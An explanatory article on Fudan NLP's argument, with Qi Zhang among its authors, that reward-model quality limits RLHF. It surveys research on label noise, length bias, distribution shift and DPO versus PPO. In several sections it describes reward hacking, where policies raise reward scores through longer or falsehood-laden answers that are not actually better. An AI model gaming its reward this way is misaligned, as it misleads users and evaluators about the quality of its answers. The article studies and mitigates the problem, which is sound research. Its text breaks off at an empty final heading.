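# Qi Zhang and Fudan NLP on reward models as the limiting factor in RLHF

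## The claim that the reward model sets the limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model then learns by trial and error to earn high scores, which replace human judgment throughout this last stage. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have argued since 2023 that the quality of the reward model limits how good the language model can become.

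One of them, Qi Zhang, is a professor of computer science at Fudan who works on natural language processing (NLP) and information retrieval, according to a biography from the ACL, the field's scholarly association. He was a corresponding author of both "Secrets of RLHF" reports, sharing that role with three colleagues on the first and two on the second, and he co-wrote most of the group's related papers.

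### How RLHF works

The process starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains this model to imitate example answers, producing the SFT model.

The SFT model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The two answers and the annotator's choice form a preference pair. Thousands of such pairs train the reward model, which is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The standard training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

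$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap into a probability. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

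where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. If both answers get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. The formula treats every label as correct, so a pair with the wrong label pushes the scores the wrong way.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, for which most early RLHF work used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of words that led to better scores than expected, while keeping each update small. A further model, the critic, supplies the expected scores. The policy does not receive the raw score. It receives

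$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to answer $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy moves away. The coefficient $\eta$ sets how much this movement costs.

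*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the answers the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters for the Fudan argument because it holds only if the reward model's scores become unreliable further from those training answers.

### Part I: an upper bound, and a fragile optimizer

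The Fudan group and colleagues at ByteDance published Part I in July 2023. They write in the introduction that reward-model quality "directly determines the upper bound of the policy model", and the claim rests mainly on this sentence. But in the same sentence they call a suitable PPO algorithm crucial, and most of the report is about PPO. Its main finding is that constraints on the policy are the key to making PPO work.

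The Fudan researchers first ran ordinary PPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. The policy settled into a few fixed patterns of answer that earned unusually high scores, which they call pattern collapse. They then tried the known remedies one at a time. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation did not help. Normalizing the rewards and cutting off extreme values delayed the collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) kept training stable for long, and the entropy version failed when one threshold was changed by 10 percent. The researchers found the KL penalty critical at a coefficient of 0.05, whereas Anthropic had earlier seen no significant effect at 0.001.

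PPO-max, their recommended version of the algorithm, combines the measures that worked:

- It normalizes and clips the rewards, then applies the KL penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word).
- It starts the critic as a copy of the reward model and trains it before PPO begins.
- It limits the size of gradients and of changes in the critic's estimates, and reuses only a small store of recent answers.
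- It mixes in some ordinary text prediction, to limit the loss of general language ability.

With these settings training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

The authors then asked annotators to compare the PPO-max models with the SFT models on prompts kept out of training. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max model 62 percent of the time and the SFT model 5 percent. On English helpfulness prompts, the margin was much smaller, 44 percent to 30. GPT-4 also judged the models against ChatGPT on harmlessness, and the English model's losses fell from 45 percent after SFT to 24 percent after PPO-max.

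These results show that RLHF can improve a model considerably even with an imperfect reward model. Because they compare a model with RLHF to one without it, they don't show which component limited the policy.

### Where the reward signal failed

The better evidence about the reward model comes from the failures in Part I. During ordinary PPO, the training loss converged and the reward rose, which normally indicates success, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The collapsed models wrote longer answers, which fell outside the range of text the reward model had learned to score. This is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through faults in the reward signal without giving better answers.

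Every version of PPO that the authors tried showed the same early change in answer length and in perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. They suggest that a bias in the reward model may be the cause. This is plausible because the versions shared a reward model and differed in the optimizer. But the versions also shared a starting policy, so the result doesn't prove that the reward model caused the change.

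Zheng and colleagues also looked at the test pairs on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed most. In each of the Chinese pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the notably longer answer, although these answers contained invented facts to varying degrees. One prompt asked who Zou Kai is. The annotators preferred a short, correct answer identifying him as an Olympic champion gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model gave a much higher score to a longer answer with a false birth date and birthplace. In the English data, the reward model gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information and high scores to answers that looked helpful but contained falsehoods. The researchers chose these pairs for the size of the disagreement, so the examples illustrate the kinds of error but not how common those errors are.

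The Fudan team also concluded that accuracy alone is not a sufficient test of a reward model. After 200 training steps, about a fifth of the way through the data, their reward model was about as accurate at picking the preferred answer as it was after a full pass, but using the 200-step version for PPO gave unsatisfactory results. The report gives no figures for this comparison. The reward model also served as the starting point for the critic, so the early version could have done harm through either the reward or the critic. The critic is the less likely cause, because its starting point had little effect on whether PPO converged in other experiments in Part I.

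This is also the closest Part I comes to testing its statement about the upper bound. A direct test would train the same policy against reward models of varying quality and compare the results. Part I lists the effects of model size and data scale among the topics it did not study, and it describes its preference data as insufficient for a full evaluation of the reward model.

The two main statements in Part I are still compatible. A policy constraint can prevent training from collapsing, while the reward model determines how much the policy can improve before the reward scores stop tracking quality.

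### How earlier and later work measured the limit

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured the effect directly at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, nine months before Part I. Neither Fudan report cites them. Human labels are too expensive for experiments of this kind, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

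The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning with PPO. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. In the best-of-$n$ case, quality peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$. This peak gives "upper bound" a precise meaning, since optimizing past it makes the answers worse.

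Several of their results support the Fudan claim. Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times did not help. A larger policy started from a better level and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's, so policy size had little effect on when optimization became harmful.

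The KL penalty helped less in these experiments than in Part I. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but did not change the best gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the kind of policy constraint Part I recommends protects against the decline in gold score but does not raise its peak.

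The gold model also labels answers much more consistently than a group of people would. It always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

Recent work puts part of the limit further back, in the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that under a simplified model the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

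$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible answers (no longer the logistic function), $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from the limited number of comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so the data cannot support a larger gain than this value with $N = 2pM$.

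Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the data limit slowly. If every answer is relevant to the prompt ($p = 1$), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by roughly 40 percent. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant, the limit starts lower and the same increase raises it by about 80 percent. A larger KL allowance does not help once the data limit binds, and it adds to the risk of over-optimization.

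The bound also applies to policies trained directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This qualifies the Fudan claim, because a better reward model can extract more of the information in the preference data but cannot add to it. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalize from one answer to another, and the theoretical model accounts for this only through $p$. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted form experimentally, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

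### The change of emphasis in Part II

Part I closes by calling PPO-max the key to success for anyone who has a good reward model, and leaves the question of what happens without one to the second report. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) published that report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, in January with the stated aim of pursuing "a more robust reward model". The two problems they name are wrong or ambiguous labels in the preference data and reward models that generalize poorly to new kinds of answer.

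The clearest difference from Part I is the treatment of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues had stressed its importance for stability, but here they remove it and find that PPO stays stable when the reward model has learned from corrected or softened labels. With the uncorrected data, the KL divergence rose sharply late in training. So some of the instability that Part I had treated by constraining the policy came from the preference labels.

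### Whose view this is

Zhang is not known to have ranked the reward model above the optimizer in any talk or interview. His name makes searching difficult, since dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists more than forty researchers called Qi Zhang, including one in Fudan's chemistry department. The Qi Zhang who worked on both reports is on the Fudan NLP group's staff list with Xuanjing Huang, Xipeng Qiu and Tao Gui, who are also credited on both. He is the first author of the textbook *大规模语言模型* ("Large-Scale Language Models"; Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), whose preface describes supervised fine-tuning and alignment with people as parts of the training behind ChatGPT.

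The closest thing to a personal statement comes from Huang, who heads the Fudan NLP Lab. In her 2025 lecture slides, *大语言模型对齐技术* ("Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models"), she writes that the quality of reward modelling directly affects how well alignment works. On another slide, she writes that training methods are no longer the bottleneck and that progress now depends on how people define and evaluate alignment. Yet her summary of the group's RLHF project does not simply rank the reward model above the optimizer, since she calls the reward-model dataset the "foundation" of alignment and PPO-max its "core". This is Huang's account, and Zhang's own position has to be inferred from the papers he signed.

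## Wrong labels, length bias and distribution shift

The Fudan researchers trace the weakness of reward models to three problems: mislabeled preference pairs, a bias toward long answers, and a policy whose answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. For each problem, they propose a fix and then train a policy with the fixed reward model. Training a policy gives better evidence about whether the reward model limits RLHF than measuring reward-model accuracy alone.

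### Wrong labels

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63 percent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73 percent among OpenAI's labellers. Some labels must therefore be wrong, and checking every label by hand would cost as much as collecting them all again.

Their solution is a vote among reward models. They trained ten on the same data, in a different random order each time. The data was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with a tenth held out for validation. The preference strength of a pair is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer:

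$$\hat\mu(x,y) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_c) - r_m(x,y_r)\big)$$

This average was negative for about 25 percent of the training pairs, meaning that the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same method, found a smaller share, about 15 percent, in OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

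To check whether negative strength indicates a wrong label, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs too, and sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the pairs with the highest strength, 54.4 percent of those near zero and 16.4 percent of those with the lowest strength. But the lowest group is only about 3 percent of the validation data, and agreement near zero is little better than chance. Reversing every label with a negative strength would therefore make many correct labels wrong.

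The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, from weakest to strongest. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than random guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50 percent. The other six tenths produced useful models, but the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. Its model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting to simple patterns.

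The simplest repair is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in the weakest pairs. In one HH-RLHF pair, the prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair has a strength of −5.86. For a reward model with exactly that gap, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-\log\sigma(-5.86) \approx 5.86$$

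as labelled, and $-\log\sigma(5.86) \approx 0.003$ once flipped. The slope of the loss matters more, because it sets how hard the pair pulls on the model. It is 0.997 before the flip, out of a possible 1, and 0.003 after it. A wrong label that the model already contradicts therefore has nearly the largest influence a pair can have. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two weakest tenths and trained on them again, the resulting models did about as well as those trained on normal data.

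Label smoothing is a milder treatment. It replaces the certain label with a probability, so that the loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's choice and $\alpha$ is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is a flip. For values in between, the loss is lowest at a finite gap of $\log((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$, which is 2.9 points for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.2$. The ordinary loss has no such minimum and keeps rewarding a wider gap.

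A third change, the adaptive margin, uses the strength of each pair to decide how far apart the two scores should be. The loss should read

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \hat\mu(x,y)\big)$$

so that a pair with a strength of 2 and a score gap of 2 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.13, and the gap keeps growing. Both papers print $\hat\mu$ outside the sigmoid. There it would be a constant, which changes the reported loss but not the gradient, and training would proceed exactly as before. The margin did affect the results, so the authors' code presumably has it inside. For a wrongly labelled pair the margin is negative, which weakens the pull of the label without reversing it. This fits the finding that reward models trained with the margin alone still lost some accuracy late in training.

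The later paper combines smoothing and margin by setting the target probability of each pair to $\sigma(\hat\mu)$. The pair about studying gets a target of 0.003, close to a full flip, and a pair with a strength near zero gets about 0.5. The loss is lowest when the new model's reward gap equals the average gap of the ten old models.

### What cleaner labels did for the policy

In Part II, PPO without a KL penalty stayed stable throughout 2,000-step runs when suspect labels were corrected or softened. The margin alone did not prevent the late jump in KL divergence, so the stability came from the treatment of those labels. But PPO-max had stayed stable for 10,000 steps with a penalty, so these shorter runs don't show that a longer run could do without one.

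The researchers then compared policies trained with the repaired reward models against one trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers to 100 prompts for each task. Each cell in the table gives wins, ties and losses for the policy trained with a repaired reward model.

| Reward model | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
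| Margin only | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 | 49 / 15 / 36 |
| Flipping | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 | 53 / 12 / 35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 | 52 / 14 / 34 |
| Smoothing by strength | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

The gain from correcting labels on harmful prompts is far too large to be chance. Flipping alone produced no gain on helpfulness prompts, and a result of 24 wins to 16 losses there could easily be luck. Wang and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels may be concentrated in the harmful-prompt data, and that training for harmlessness may conflict with training for helpfulness. The Reddit results fit the first explanation, since that dataset has fewer suspect pairs and flipping alone helped less than the margin did.

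GPT-4 labelled the pairs used to validate preference strength and also judged the final answers. If GPT-4 and the reward models share a bias, both checks will favour the method. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 91 percent of the time and with one another 93 percent of the time, so GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for them on these prompts. Every model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters, which the paper lists as a limitation.

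The reward models could share a bias toward length. In the example about studying, the rejected answer is a paragraph long and the chosen one is four words. Flipping that label is right, but a vote among reward models that all score longer answers higher would also overturn correct labels where the shorter answer was chosen. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended prompts, the policies trained with repaired reward models wrote 356 to 386 tokens on average, compared with 338 for the ordinary version. They also scored higher, so the extra length may reflect fuller answers, or it may come from a length bias in the vote.

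### Length bias

Three months before Part II, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), including Zhang, studied the bias toward long answers that the group had noticed in Part I. In *Loose lips sink ships*, they argue that length is a confounding factor. Annotators may simply like longer answers, and longer answers may also be more helpful. In both cases length predicts the label, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself.

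They measured at most a moderate correlation between an answer's length and its score from the ordinary reward model. The Pearson coefficient was 0.39 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ (an open multilingual model), 0.28 for one based on Meta's LLaMA, and 0.18 for one based on Alpaca (a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions). Reinforcement learning can still turn a moderate correlation into a large effect, because the policy can easily raise its score by writing more.

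Their repair trains two reward models together, using a technique called product of experts. A main model with 7 billion parameters is meant to learn what people want. A much smaller one, with 560 million, is meant to learn only length. Several handicaps push the small model toward crude features: its size, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input, which blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number intact. The training loss applies to the product of the two outputs:

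$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

Multiplying the models' outputs adds their logarithms, so each model contributes part of the score gap between two answers. Suppose the annotator chose the longer answer and the small model scores it 3 points higher. The combined loss is only 0.05, so the main model learns little from the pair. If the annotator chose the shorter answer, the small model's 3-point gap favors the rejected answer, the loss is 3.05, and the main model has to learn another feature that explains the choice. After training, the researchers discard the small model and use only the main one for PPO.

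For the Alpaca policy on HH-RLHF, the mean answer length was 513 after supervised fine-tuning, 689 after ordinary PPO and 586 after PPO with the repaired reward model. (The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is probably characters, because training capped answers at 512 tokens.) The repair removed about three-fifths of the length that ordinary PPO had added. A policy trained on the length model alone reached 684, almost the same as ordinary PPO, which supports the diagnosis of length bias. The repair had a much smaller effect on the other policies: mean length fell from 503 to 485 for LLaMA and from 513 to 507 for BLOOMZ.

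Human annotators gave the Alpaca policy trained with the repaired reward model a win rate of 57.5 percent against ordinary PPO, counting a tie as half a win. Its win rate against the SFT model was only 54.2 percent, so the annotators would probably have rated ordinary PPO little or no better than the SFT model. Four of the five reward models that Shen and colleagues used as checks scored this policy's shorter answers slightly lower than those from ordinary PPO, though these reward models may also have had a length bias.

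The evidence that the method separates length from quality is weaker. The BLOOMZ reward model's accuracy rose only from 66.9 to 67.5 percent. Its length correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.30, and the LLaMA version's fell from 0.28 to 0.22. The model meant to capture only length reached 66.6 percent accuracy in the same comparison, within a point of the main model. Either crude features explain nearly all of reward models' accuracy on this data, or the length model had learned much more than length. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces the bias but may not eliminate it.

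In a summarization test in their appendix, PPO produced summaries with a mean length of 51 with the KL penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter version 58 percent of the time. A KL penalty can thus hide a length bias by keeping the policy from exploiting it.

### Distribution shift

Even with cleaner labels and less length bias, the reward model has trained only on answers from the SFT model. The policy's answers become less like these as PPO changes it. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model then scored different answers to the same prompt almost equally, which leaves PPO with little to learn from. Labelling new comparisons after every round of training would solve this but is expensive.

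MetaRM, their alternative, uses the old labels and unlabelled answers from the current policy. It depends on a measure of how far apart the reward model places $k$ answers $s_1,\dots,s_k$ to one prompt:

$$\mathcal{J}_\theta = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair of answers.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute $\mathcal{J}_\theta$ on a batch of answers from the current policy.
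2. Move the reward model's parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that increases $\mathcal{J}_\theta$, giving temporary parameters $\theta'$.
3. Compute the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of the original preference pairs, using $\theta'$.
4. Take the gradient of that loss at $\theta'$ and use it to update the original parameters $\theta$.

The temporary step makes the reward model learn from the old pairs as if it already distinguished sharply between the new answers. To a first approximation, this favours updates from the labelled data that also spread out the scores of the policy's current output.

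But the extra objective rewards a gap between scores even when the worse answer scores higher. Because it uses the absolute value of the difference, scores of 2 and 0 for a good and a bad answer give the same $\mathcal{J}_\theta$ as scores of 0 and 2. Information about which answer is better comes only from the original pairs. If that information doesn't generalize to the new answers, MetaRM can widen the gaps between scores without making the reward model more accurate.

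The researchers alternated between retraining the reward model and running PPO for several rounds. Human annotators compared each round's policy with the SFT model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
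| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69 / 19 |

The win rate peaked in round 3 for dialogue and round 4 for summaries. A drop of four points on about 100 prompts could be chance, but the win rate fell in all three tasks, and GPT-4's ratings peaked in the same rounds. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse, as Gao and colleagues had found with a fixed reward model. MetaRM therefore seems to delay over-optimization rather than prevent it.

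Human annotators also preferred MetaRM's best round to ordinary PPO, by 58 percent to 18 on harmlessness and 67 to 5 on helpfulness. This comparison somewhat favors MetaRM, because the researchers picked its best round after seeing the results, and ordinary PPO appears to have had only one round of training. These runs also used a KL penalty of 0.05, so they did not test whether the stability that cleaner labels gave without a penalty would last over repeated rounds.

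Part II also adds a contrastive loss to improve generalization. The loss trains the reward model to produce similar internal representations when it processes the same answer twice with small random changes, and different representations for different answers. Policies trained with this reward model did slightly better than the baseline.

### Later work on the same faults

In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation* (August 2025), Zang, Ning and colleagues, including Zhang, proposed a cause in the architecture of reward models. A typical reward model reads text in one direction and takes its score from the last token. When they masked a growing share of each test sequence, starting from the beginning, accuracy held steady at first and dropped sharply only after 80 percent was masked. The model also scores the two answers separately, so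 it never compares them word by word. To address this, they train the reward model to imitate the attention patterns of a small language model that reads both answers together, in both directions.

With a reward model of 8 billion parameters, this method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar preference data from 64.8 to 68.1 percent, while label flipping reached 66.0 percent. The paper concludes that faulty attention is a more fundamental limit than noisy labels. A two-point difference is weak evidence for that ranking, and adding label flipping to the method improved it further, which suggests that the two faults are at least partly separate. The paper was withdrawn in September 2025 and posted again in January 2026.

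Noisy labels have also remained a problem for researchers elsewhere. *DORM* (2025), from Georgia Tech and Amazon, gives each preference pair a weight instead of correcting its label. The starting weights depend on how uncertain the reward model is and how far its predictions disagree with the labels, and further training adjusts them to improve results on validation data. With 50,000 pairs, a 12-billion-parameter reward model reached 90.5 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Zang and colleagues' best model, trained on HH-RLHF, averaged about 73 percent across the four RewardBench categories they report. The models and data differ too much to compare the methods fairly, but the gap suggests that the Fudan group was trying to improve reward models that were weak by later standards.

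Accuracy can also miss a fault altogether. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model's confidence falls when prompts contain typos or irrelevant details, or when answers come in another format or language. The lead author is at Fudan, but Zhang did not take part. They measure confidence as the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred answer. If a typo shrinks a score gap from 2 points to 0.5, this probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62, but the reward model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged. To measure how serious the weakness is, the researchers divide the average fall across many pairs by its standard deviation, and they use a statistical test to rule out chance. They repeat this for ten kinds of change, and report that reward models with such weaknesses produce worse results when used to train a policy.

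## Whether the reward matters more than the optimizer

A faulty reward can limit RLHF even if a better optimizer would help just as much. The Fudan papers also imply that preference data and reward-model training matter more than changes to policy optimization. Direct preference optimization (DPO) bears on this claim because it trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

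### DPO and its implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the method in three steps. The first is to find the best policy for a given reward $r$ under a KL penalty of strength $\eta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\eta\big)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best because the penalized reward of any policy $\pi$ equals

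$$\eta\log Z(x) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big)$$

and only the second term depends on $\pi$. It costs nothing when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the total otherwise.

The second step solves the first equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \eta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \eta\log Z(x)$$

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and the policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$:

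$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)} - \eta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The policy has an implicit reward, $\eta\log(\pi/\pi^{\text{SFT}})$, which is high for answers it is more likely to write than the SFT model is. Training needs no critic and no new answers from the policy.

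DPO learns from the same preference pairs as a reward model, with the same kind of loss. A wrong label therefore trains the policy itself to favor the worse answer, and if annotators tended to choose longer answers, the policy can lower its loss by making long answers more likely. As in reward-model training, the pairs whose labels the model most strongly contradicts have the most influence, and these can include mislabelled ones. Label flipping and smoothing would also work with DPO, since they change only the labels or the loss, but MetaRM would not, because it retrains a separate reward model.

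Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. If that held generally, a separate reward model would add little.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested whether the implicit reward is as good as an explicit one. They trained both kinds on the same pairs, using three language models of 2 or 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. The two did about equally well on new pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52 percent of experiments, but on pairs from other datasets the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average under such shifts, and at most 7 percent lower. It also did worse when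 the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers.

They then ran DPO in rounds. In each round, the policy generated new answers, one of the two rewards labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. The table gives the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

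| Reward used for labelling | After ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

This comes close to the direct test missing from Part I, because only the reward differed while the starting model, prompts and optimizer stayed the same. The better reward produced the better policy, but the evidence comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model.

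### Changing one component at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the components more broadly. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and measured average performance on 11 benchmarks covering skills from coding to safety. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Component | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | from 51.5 to 61.0 |
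| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, on five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model | 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Training prompts | more math and coding prompts | 62.8 to 62.4 |

Data made by far the largest difference. Part of the range comes from two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on the newer set cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without these two datasets, the range is 56.2 to 61.0, still several times the effect of the algorithm. Training on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated answers and ratings, gave a score of 61.0, compared with 58.1 for about 159,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset behind most of the Fudan experiments.

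UltraFeedback also allows a cleaner test of the labels, because it has both an overall score for each answer and separate ratings for different aspects of quality. When the researchers derived preferences from the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score, the result rose from 60.3 to 61.0. That gain equals the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO.

Improving the reward model did less. The larger reward model raised the score on grade-school math problems from 53 to 58 but left most other results about the same. Training the smaller one on more datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

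The larger reward model was nonetheless much better at choosing between answers. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the larger one raised the average by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. This test covered only the benchmarks that require long answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the PPO results. Still, they suggest that PPO captured only a small part of the improvement, which would make the optimizer the limiting factor.

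Ivison and colleagues rank the components in the order the table lists them. Their results support the Fudan emphasis on preference data but not the idea that reward-model training matters more than the algorithm. But the order of those two is uncertain. With Llama 3 8B as the starting model, PPO scored 0.8 points higher than DPO, and a larger reward model added another 0.9. PPO also differs from DPO in having a separate reward model, so part of its advantage may come from the reward model rather than the optimizer.

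The experiments with prompts also point to poor generalization. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models, PPO on prompts from the math benchmark's training set raised the math score from the SFT model's 46 to as much as 62. With the smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO on math prompts gave worse math results than PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, perhaps because the model scored unfamiliar prompts poorly.

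### Why accuracy is not enough

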